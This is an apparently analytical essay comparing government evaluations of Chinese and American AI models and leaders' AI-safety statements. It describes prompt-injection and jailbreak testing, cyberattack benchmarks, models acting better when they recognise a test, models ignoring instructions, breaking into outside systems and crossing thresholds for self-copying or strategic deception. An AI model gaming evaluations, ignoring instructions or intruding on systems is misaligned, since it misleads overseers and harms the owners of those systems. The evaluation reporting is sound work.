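NIST's later announcements about Chinese models, including the one on Kimi K3, include no comment from Lutnick and are more restrained than the first. The first had the phrase "Shortcomings and Risks" in its headline, while most of the later headlines only name the model.

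### How far behind Chinese models are

CAISI's next two assessments were mainly about capability. The first, in December 2025, covered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI called the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. "Modest" seems to slightly understate the gain in hacking, where the score on one of the two tests rose from 36.7% to 50.5%, though the other did not change. Kimi K2 Thinking also had the best score of all seven models on one mathematics test, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

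The model's censorship varied by language. When users asked in Chinese, it agreed on average with about 26% of the party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic, so a test only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek study, so these percentages can't be compared with that study's.

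For V4 Pro, CAISI estimated a gap in months. Its method comes from school exams and treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The chance that the model solves the task is:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

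DeepSeek's results implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate differed largely because it used different tests. V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it solved 46% of a private set of abstract puzzles, while GPT-5.5 solved 79%. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test results are more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look worst.

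CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, so the overall gap depends on which subjects were chosen. The gap was much smaller in mathematics than in software. CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Seven months earlier, Lutnick's department, which includes CAISI, had presented DeepSeek as more expensive than a comparable American model.

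| Chinese model | Tester | What was compared | American model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long ones | 4 to 7 months |

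UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. These figures measure how long ago an American company released a model of the same standard, not how much better the newest American models are. On ExploitBench, for example, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview at 57.2%.

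### GLM-5.2's mixed results

GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI tested it on work in a simulated office, where attackers hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. For each kind of attack, the testers used the most effective of 31 publicly known methods, and none hijacked the model. An automated system then searched for new attacks designed for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second result is less certain because it covers only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions.

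GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 requests for help with clearly malicious attacks. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best, but even that one tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 helped when the purpose was not obviously malicious. It never refused to build the attack in ten ExploitBench tasks, each with up to 300 steps. Whether this is a fault depends on the user, because a company testing its own software makes the same requests as a criminal. Hugging Face's staff would probably have called it a strength, since they turned to a Chinese model after American ones refused to analyse malicious code. CAISI's narrower conclusion, that an attacker who leaves out the word "victim" can get a lot of help, is hard to dispute.

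GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. A made-up laboratory procedure would therefore look as dangerous on this test as an equally detailed real one.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

By summer 2026 the testers were focused mainly on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests. The most realistic was an attack on a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to complete and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

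Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released American models did so in six and seven. The target network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks, but it never reached the final stage of running arbitrary code, which the strongest models reached in about 20 of the 41 tasks.

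GLM-5.3 came out the following month and quickly changed this picture. In its September 17 assessment, CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On October 2, Japan's institute wrote, based on GLM-5.2, that only limited skill at building advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models. Four weeks later it published results for GLM-5.3, which had reached the most advanced level in eight tasks, compared with one for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞.

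ExploitBench makes it possible to compare what Z.AI reported with what governments found:

| Model | Z.AI's figure | CAISI's figure | Japan's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21.4%, then 24% jointly with UK AISI | 17.5%, then 21.0% after changing the settings |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 32%, jointly with UK AISI | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | About 61% | 3.8%, then 52.1% after changing the settings |

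CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan's institute usually allowed one. Otherwise the figures agree closely, which supports Z.AI's numbers.

The agreement is less surprising given that the developer and the rival government both benefit from a high score in this case. Z.AI can use it to advertise the model's skill, and American officials can use it to warn that the model is dangerous. Their interests conflict on general ability, where DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates differed by six months. Japan's result is useful because its institute has less at stake either way.

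Japan's institute also warned against reading too much into the scores. It ran V8 by itself, without the browser's other defences, so a successful attack on V8 would not be enough to take over someone's computer. The vulnerabilities were already public, and the model may have seen descriptions of them in training. The institute added that a failure in one set-up doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill, since attackers can try as many other set-ups as they like.

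Two private companies also tested GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

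Fasano and colleagues, who published through Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so this result most needs an outside check. But they also wrote that GLM-5.3's skills could help defenders, a point they would probably have left out if the paper were an advertisement.

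### Is the comparison fair?

In the safeguard tests, the American models had two layers of protection and the Chinese models had one, which makes the comparison unfair for some purposes. CAISI warns that tests through the developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. In Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, added safeguards greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that the difference could be large.

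How useful CAISI's comparison is depends on what the reader wants to know. It suits a company choosing between running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and buying access to Claude. With GLM-5.2, the company would get the version CAISI tested, unless it added its own filters. With Claude, it would get both of Anthropic's layers of safeguards.

The comparison applies only indirectly to people who use a Chinese developer's own app. Some evidence suggests that safeguards outside the model would not have prevented DeepSeek's poor results. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that three kinds of attack on V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official programming interface succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. None of the attacks needed much expertise, and the model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. These results support CAISI's general finding about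 DeepSeek, although they concern a later model than the three in the 2025 study.

The comparison can't show which country's developers are better at training a model to refuse. To test that, CAISI would have to compare models with the same layers of safeguards, such as DeepSeek's and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public. The 2025 study included gpt-oss, but NIST didn't specify in its announcement which American models produced the 8% figure. If gpt-oss was one of them and did about as well as the others, the missing outer layer explains little of the gap with DeepSeek's 94%.

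Several findings don't depend on the outer layer of safeguards on American models. The capability scores come from tests with that layer off, and the finding that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other Chinese models comes from comparing models with one layer each. If an attacker removes the built-in layer, open-weight models will refuse less often than any of CAISI's refusal rates indicate.

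Some critics object to the purpose of American security research rather than its methods. Huxiu published a Chinese commentary with its translation of the Center for a New American Security's report. The commentary argued that the "security threats" were ultimately material for lobbying the government to hold China back. It was about the think tank, not CAISI, but the same suspicion applies to a testing centre that works for the commerce secretary.

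CAISI's best defence is that it has published some results it would have left out if it only wanted to frighten customers away from Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper than its American equivalent on most tests and GLM-5.2 hard to hijack. It also described Kimi K3 as well below the best American models at a time when many Americans were alarmed about Chinese hacking. It is more reasonable to be suspicious of how the results are used afterwards, because a politician can quote the factor of 12 and ignore the finding on GLM-5.2.

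### How Chinese institutions test models

China has no exact equivalent of CAISI's series. CAICT, the state research institute, mostly publishes its safety test results without naming the models. Anonymous results can show regulators which problems are common, and developers may be more willing to take part if bad scores won't be published under their names. But a customer can't use the results to choose a model, and a developer that did well can't prove it.

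Because of this anonymity, CAICT's tests also contribute little to international competition. China could respond to CAISI with a table showing where American models fail, but CAICT has mostly not provided one.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, names the models in its risk reports, which cover models from several countries, but it doesn't rank the countries. It measures each model against two thresholds for each type of risk: a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. In 2025 it found that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models had crossed it for persuasion and manipulation, and a few reasoning models had crossed it for copying themselves or for strategic deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

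The cyberattack result is now out of date, since GLM-5.3 can build working attacks on its own. Testing models against fixed thresholds is still useful, because a country whose models are all past the yellow line has a problem even if its rival's models are worse. CAISI's comparisons between countries can hide this. For example, an American reader of the 2025 DeepSeek study might easily overlook that the American models still complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests.

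### When models recognise the test

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Chow reported that Chinese models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes this assumption less safe.

Suppose two models would each obey a malicious instruction 40% of the time in real use, but always behave well when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 75% of tests and the second recognises none, testers will find that the first obeys 10% of the time and the second 40%. They will conclude that the first is four times as safe, although the two are equally safe in real use.

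American models may have had an advantage in 2025 because they were better at recognising tests, but nobody can say how large it was without going back to the logs. Chinese models are now nearly as good at this, so comparisons between the two countries should be fairer in this respect. The rates themselves deserve less trust, because both countries' models may behave better when they recognise a test.

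Tests of skill are less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model can't produce a working attack on V8 by guessing that it is in a test, so a high ExploitBench score reflects real skill. A low score is more ambiguous, since a model that recognised the test could hold back. CAISI's simulated office is probably more vulnerable to this problem than ExploitBench, because a model can pass by ignoring an instruction that looks like a trap.

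### Do joint tests persuade more people?

A result is harder to dismiss as American protectionism when a second government is involved. UK AISI has its own staff and reputation, and it publishes unfavorable findings about American models too, such as the universal jailbreak it found for GPT-5.5. To exaggerate the results for Kimi K3, CAISI would have needed British officials to go along with it.

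A joint test usually has one set-up, so a mistake in it can affect every participant's result. If the Japanese and American institutes had worked together on GLM-5.3 from the beginning, they might both have started with 0.61. Separate tests that reach the same answer are better evidence, so the three figures for GLM-5.3 are more reliable together than a single figure from a joint test would be. The governments could still agree on methods beforehand. An international network of testing bodies has begun to do this, and NIST announced that it had published a list of key practices and open questions.

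Joint testing is less persuasive to people in China because Britain and Japan are American allies. The think tank report that Huxiu translated recommended that Washington coordinate its allies against the spread of Chinese AI, and a reader in Beijing could reasonably see a joint assessment as part of that plan.

Customers in countries that buy from both sides are a more realistic audience. They would be most convinced by a tester that runs the same questions on American and Chinese models and publishes every result with the model's name. Japan's institute came close when it tested two Chinese models and an American one, and reported that a Chinese model was the best at building attacks. Neither U.S. officials nor Z.AI could easily blame the other for that result, though officials could cite it as a warning and Z.AI could cite it as an endorsement.

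## What national leaders say about safe AI

Officials in Tokyo and Washington can rerun each other's tests of GLM-5.3, but they have no way to measure a president's promise that AI will stay under human control. Readers can better judge such a promise by asking whom the leader wanted to persuade, which rival the statement made look worse, and what the leader's government did afterwards.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

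On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech to foreign officials and other guests. He made four "observations", on openness, security, culture and global governance (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

Xi discussed safety under security, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He did not say what threshold a model must not cross, when the monitoring should be in place, or who would decide that people had lost control. He also told his guests that China was improving its own laws and ethical principles so that AI would be "safe, secure and controllable".

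Right after calling for human control of AI, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He did not name the United States, but most of his audience probably understood whom he meant, because it had restricted China's access to advanced chips on national security grounds for years. *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, merged the two points into one sentence. The pairing is useful to China because a government that endorses the passage out of worry about runaway AI also endorses an objection to American export controls.

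Xi used much of the rest of the speech to seek partners. He encouraged open source and said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He also welcomed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai that China had proposed. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

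These pledges are the easiest part of the speech to check because they include numbers. The training pledge works out to only 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. A ministry in Nairobi probably gains more from the free models that Chinese companies were already releasing.

Xi recommended both openness and control in the speech but did not explain how to combine them. Free models like these are harder to control because anyone can download and alter them, so companies have had to work out the problem themselves. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights four weeks after the speech, and in its December policy DeepSeek promised stricter checks before it releases its strongest models openly.

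### How far Chinese rules support the speech

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, covers similar topics in more detail. A national standards committee published the first version in 2024. Version 2.0, from September 2025, included preventing loss of control among its principles ten months before Xi spoke in Shanghai. Chinese specialists had been working on the problem for some time, so Xi did not invent his line about human control for foreign guests.

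However, the framework is guidance, and companies face no fine for ignoring it. A comprehensive AI law could add penalties. China has been planning one since at least 2023, when the State Council put a draft on its legislative agenda, but has not passed it. Meanwhile, lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has included an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring, but sets no specific test for developers to pass.

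The existing binding rules mostly cover services offered to the public and the content they produce. This part of *anquan* has had legal force for years, but the part Xi emphasised to foreigners in Shanghai has been covered mostly by recommendations.

The planned law will show how much the speech affects policy. Chinese companies will lose some of the freedom that has made their models popular abroad if the law requires developers to prove that a powerful model is controllable before they release its weights. If the law lets companies decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release, "always under human control" will remain only an aspiration for downloaded copies.

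### The American line from Paris to Washington

JD Vance, the US vice president, set the Trump administration's tone at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told world leaders and executives, saying he had come to talk about opportunity. He mainly criticised European regulation, which he considered excessive. He also warned governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, saying those states would try to infiltrate their information infrastructure.

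Vance dismissed safety concerns about what AI might do by itself, but he warned customers that choosing the wrong supplier would compromise their security. The US government has used this argument about suppliers ever since, including in its case against DeepSeek.

The United States and Britain soon declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In June the Commerce Department removed "Safety" from the name of its testing centre, and by September Lutnick was citing the centre's results as proof of American dominance.

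Trump's position had barely changed by September 24, 2026, when Xi visited the White House. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes a post from that morning in which Trump wrote that super intelligence, his name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Trump was arguing for unfettered development to preserve America's lead.

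On this argument, being ahead is a form of safety, because if China will build dangerous systems anyway, an American pause only means that China gets them first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reasoned the same way in November, when he called the lead of US laboratories the best defence against Chinese models that attackers were using.

A lead protects a country only if somebody uses the time to prepare, such as by fixing vulnerable software before a rival's model can exploit it. Chinese models are 3 to 12 months behind, so the time is short, and it won't get longer if both sides speed up. Beijing could also make the same argument just as well, citing American models as a reason not to slow down.

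### A new name and a task force

Five days after Xi's welcome at the White House, Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order applies to official letters, websites and reports. Trump had earlier complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

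The name "super intelligence" is a claim about capability, and it makes official statements about safety harder to interpret. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, which is what OpenAI's leaders proposed to limit in November. In a federal document, the same phrase can now refer to a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits, so officials who promise to control super intelligence could mean either.

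On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

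Trump said the force's purpose was to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of Americans. He put leadership first, and the job went to an intelligence chief, although Commerce is the department that tests models. The force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. That could give safety advocates a chance to influence its work, but Trump set no deadline and asked for no report in his announcement.

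### What the White House accord requires

The best-known American safety statement of the year came on the same day as the renaming order. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia after meeting with technology executives. The paper calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while other accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

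Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies promise that their technology will behave as intended and that they will fix problems promptly. They also agree to work with outside auditors, who check that the controls work and that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

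The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but TechSpot found no penalty for breaking it. Companies can also apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The Chinese company DeepSeek accepted stricter terms when it hired Concordia AI, which could publish its results without DeepSeek's approval. A signatory could therefore comply fully with the American accord and still disclose less than DeepSeek did.

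The clause on hacking is the most useful part. It is vague, and "unintended" presumably means unintended by the developer, so a model that attacks a network on its owner's orders would not violate it. But a break-in usually has a victim, who may disclose it even if the auditor doesn't. Models from four of the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. If it happens again, critics can cite the signed promise.

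Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the accord was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy. This makes the American public its main audience. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) noted that demands for tighter guardrails were growing at the time. The accord also competes with a domestic alternative, legislation by Congress or the states, because it helps the administration and the companies argue that such laws are unnecessary.

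Commentators agreed that the accord leaves companies to regulate themselves, but disagreed about whether that was good. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) thought it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Until that happens, Illinois' requirement for an annual independent audit is stronger than anything the companies signed in Washington.

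### Trump and Xi in Washington

The U.S. and Chinese governments achieved more on AI during Xi's state visit than Trump's post that morning had suggested. They had just held an official dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. By the end of the visit, they had agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

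Both governments published the agreement in nearly the same words, which makes it hard for either to deny it later. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes an exchange of views on "risks and benefits related to AI" and puts the next exchange in November. The American version, printed beside it in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), uses "SI" instead of "AI" and puts the next exchange "by" November.

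The two governments' accounts only clearly differed on what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's official text used "AI" throughout. The disagreement is minor, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports that the other has agreed to something.

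In Washington, Xi repeated his line about human control with much less criticism than in Shanghai. He spoke of a shared "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. The American audience therefore heard an invitation, while developing countries had heard the same promise alongside a complaint about the United States. Xi proposed no specific limit on either occasion, so Trump was not obviously wrong to say that China also wanted to leave AI where it was.

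### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on November 19 at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. They still disagreed publicly about regulation. Trump warned that rules could hamper innovation, and Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Accounts of the private talks differ more. In the official Chinese readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), only Xi talks about AI safety. He says the two countries "should" coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump wants more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

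BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into its definition. Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that an agreement on military AI was one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

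| Account | What the leaders did about AI | Does it report an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout | Xi called for coordination on risks and for human control; Trump called for cooperation | No, only what each leader wanted |
| Trump's side, via BigGo Finance | They discussed superintelligence and minimum guardrails | Yes, on guardrails |
| Bessent, via AsiaOne | They agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions | Yes, on military use |

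The three accounts agree only that the leaders discussed AI and both wanted some kind of cooperation on it. The Chinese readout and Bessent both mention people staying in charge, but Xi was speaking of AI in general. The evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement, and the Chinese readout does not mention it.

Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no major military operation should start without a human. If a drone chose its own targets, the first version would require a person to take part in each choice, while the second would let a general launch the operation and leave every later decision to the drone.

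Even the broader version requires less than Xi's phrase. A tired officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in the decisions but hardly controls them. The United States might not have to change much to comply, because a 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, had already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using autonomous weapons.

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put the agreement in writing. Bessent's agreement would cover far more, but its record is less clear. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how it would work.

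The rivalry continued despite the friendly mood. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and in the interview about the military agreement Bessent described Chinese AI models as "dangerous". He didn't mention the exchange due in November or the incident channel, and neither appeared in the Chinese readout. Both may have been proceeding privately, but they were the two promises from Washington that the public could most easily have checked.

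### European, British and Indian leaders

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke at the same Paris summit as Vance in February 2025. She said AI had to be safe and that this was the purpose of the EU's AI Act, but she also promised to cut red tape. She was offering citizens protection and telling investors who might prefer America that Europe would be easier to work in. The practical result favoured the investors, as that November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to postpone the act's duties for high-risk systems.

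India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit. He called for open-source systems and for global standards that would address risks and build trust, and he wanted poorer countries to share the benefits. Xi said something similar in Shanghai 17 months later, but added the complaint about national security. Modi also offered to host the next summit, which India held in New Delhi in February 2026. India was more worried about missing out on the technology than about losing control of it, and the summit's name suited that concern. The first meeting in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit, while India's was called the AI Impact Summit.

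Britain's newest initiative came from King Charles III, who has no power to regulate AI. He invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months later Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among those who signed ten principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 4, 2026). The signatories promised "a human-centred approach". Four of those five companies had signed Trump's accord less than ten weeks earlier. Their willingness to sign both is welcome, but it also suggests that signing requires very little of them.

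### Cheap talk, or terms that others must meet

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still convey information, but conveys less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. By this reasoning, an American official learns almost nothing when Xi promises human control, because a Chinese government that planned to race ahead would promise the same. Chinese officials likewise learn almost nothing when Trump talks about guardrails.

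The incident channel has better prospects because neither government wants to retaliate for an accident. Imagine that an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese bank, and that Beijing considers an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would always make that call after a deliberate attack too, the call is worthless and Beijing's estimate stays at 50%. If it would do so only one time in five, the chance that it was really an accident rises to 83%:

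0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

An attacker will be less willing to make a false call if the caller is expected to back it up with evidence, such as the agent's logs. The September agreement created the channel but does not mention this requirement. Without such evidence, the channel could still speed up communication in a crisis but would do less to make either side believe the other.

The opposing view is that leaders' statements matter because officials adopt the wording, companies write policies to match, and critics quote the promise when someone breaks it. Bessent, for example, repeated the term "SI" on television. In China, where officials and companies pay close attention to the leader's phrases, DeepSeek's December policy listed loss of control among the risks it covers. Xi's speech may not have influenced that policy, though, because the risk was already in China's framework and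 in the EU's code of practice.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are a better test because enough time has passed to count results. By 2025, more than half of the signatories had published the safety policies they promised, though none of the Chinese signatories had. The promise was therefore not empty, but publishing a policy is much easier than making a model safe.

In July 2023 leading AI developers made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Three months later Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The 2026 accord could likewise lead to binding rules, and an act of Congress would be harder to undo than an executive order.

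Leaders' statements are most likely to constrain anyone when they include something a hostile reader can check, such as Xi's 5,000 training places or the accord's clause on hacking. Bessent's military agreement could soon be another example. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments then publish the same sentence about military AI, China will find it much harder to deny that it agreed.

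## Ethical commitments in sales and state contracts

Promises made at summits rarely carry penalties for breaking them. Companies and governments can make them more binding by writing them into a contract, a certificate or a law, but the buyer still needs a way to tell if the supplier breaks them.

### How a promise becomes part of a product

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as build weapons or spy on people. A developer can usually enforce the policy by cutting off a customer's account, unless it has released the model's weights. Contract terms can also bind the developer. For example, a bank might insist that the developer never train on records of the bank's customers.

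Independent auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, if it manages AI risks systematically. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is safe. Anyone can check promises about political content without an auditor, for example by asking a chatbot about Taiwan, although people will disagree about which answers are neutral.

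Suppose a supplier would gain *G* by breaking a promise and lose *L* if someone found out, and the chance of discovery is *p*. Breaking the promise pays when:

*G* > *p* × *L*

If cheating saves €1 million and getting caught would cost €20 million, cheating is profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 5%. Even a large penalty therefore does little to deter cheating where hardly anyone can check for it, such as on a classified military network.

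### Europe's plan to sell trust

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the Commission, called ethical AI "a win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe". Two years later the Commission proposed the AI Act, whose first article lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's aims.

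The reasoning was plausible because buyers can't judge safety for themselves, and a legally backed mark might persuade a cautious hospital to buy. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two. But the act applies to everyone who sells in the EU, so an American or Chinese company that complies gets the same mark. European developers gain an advantage only if they can comply more cheaply, or if buyers prefer a European supplier anyway.

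Many of the EU AI Act's most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their developers must manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. For most of these uses, the developer assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can inspect the paperwork later. A large company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

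These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and the Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the amendment took effect on July 27 and moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

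The postponement came six days before the first deadline, so a careful developer would already have paid for most of its preparations. For another 16 months, it would compete with rivals that had not spent that money. Companies may remember this the next time the EU sets a deadline. The EU did keep the act's bans on certain uses and its duties for general-purpose models, which had started in 2025.

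### What Mistral sells

Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, stood to gain the most from a European trust mark, yet it was among those that wanted the delay. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of dozens of European companies in an open letter asking for a two-year pause. Mistral did not oppose every commitment, and it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI the same month.

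Mistral's main ethical selling point is that customers can keep control of their data by running its models on their own servers. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Customers can verify this promise unusually well, because if the model runs on a machine with no outside connection, the data can't leave, whatever Mistral's intentions. For data that Mistral handles itself, European privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches. A scandal would also remove many customers' reason for choosing the company.

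The promise is weaker when customers buy Mistral's models through an American cloud service such as Microsoft's. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. Mistral also competes with Chinese open-weight models, which customers can run on the same disconnected server, often without a licence fee. Compared with those models, Mistral offers European support staff, is subject to European courts, and does not raise worries about Chinese influence.

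Many European buyers may not care much about that difference. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues) cites an Artificial Analysis survey from early 2025 in which 87% of 292 European AI users said they would be willing to use Chinese models. People who say they are willing may not buy, and those interested enough in AI to answer the survey may not resemble hospital administrators. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that European customers insist on European values.

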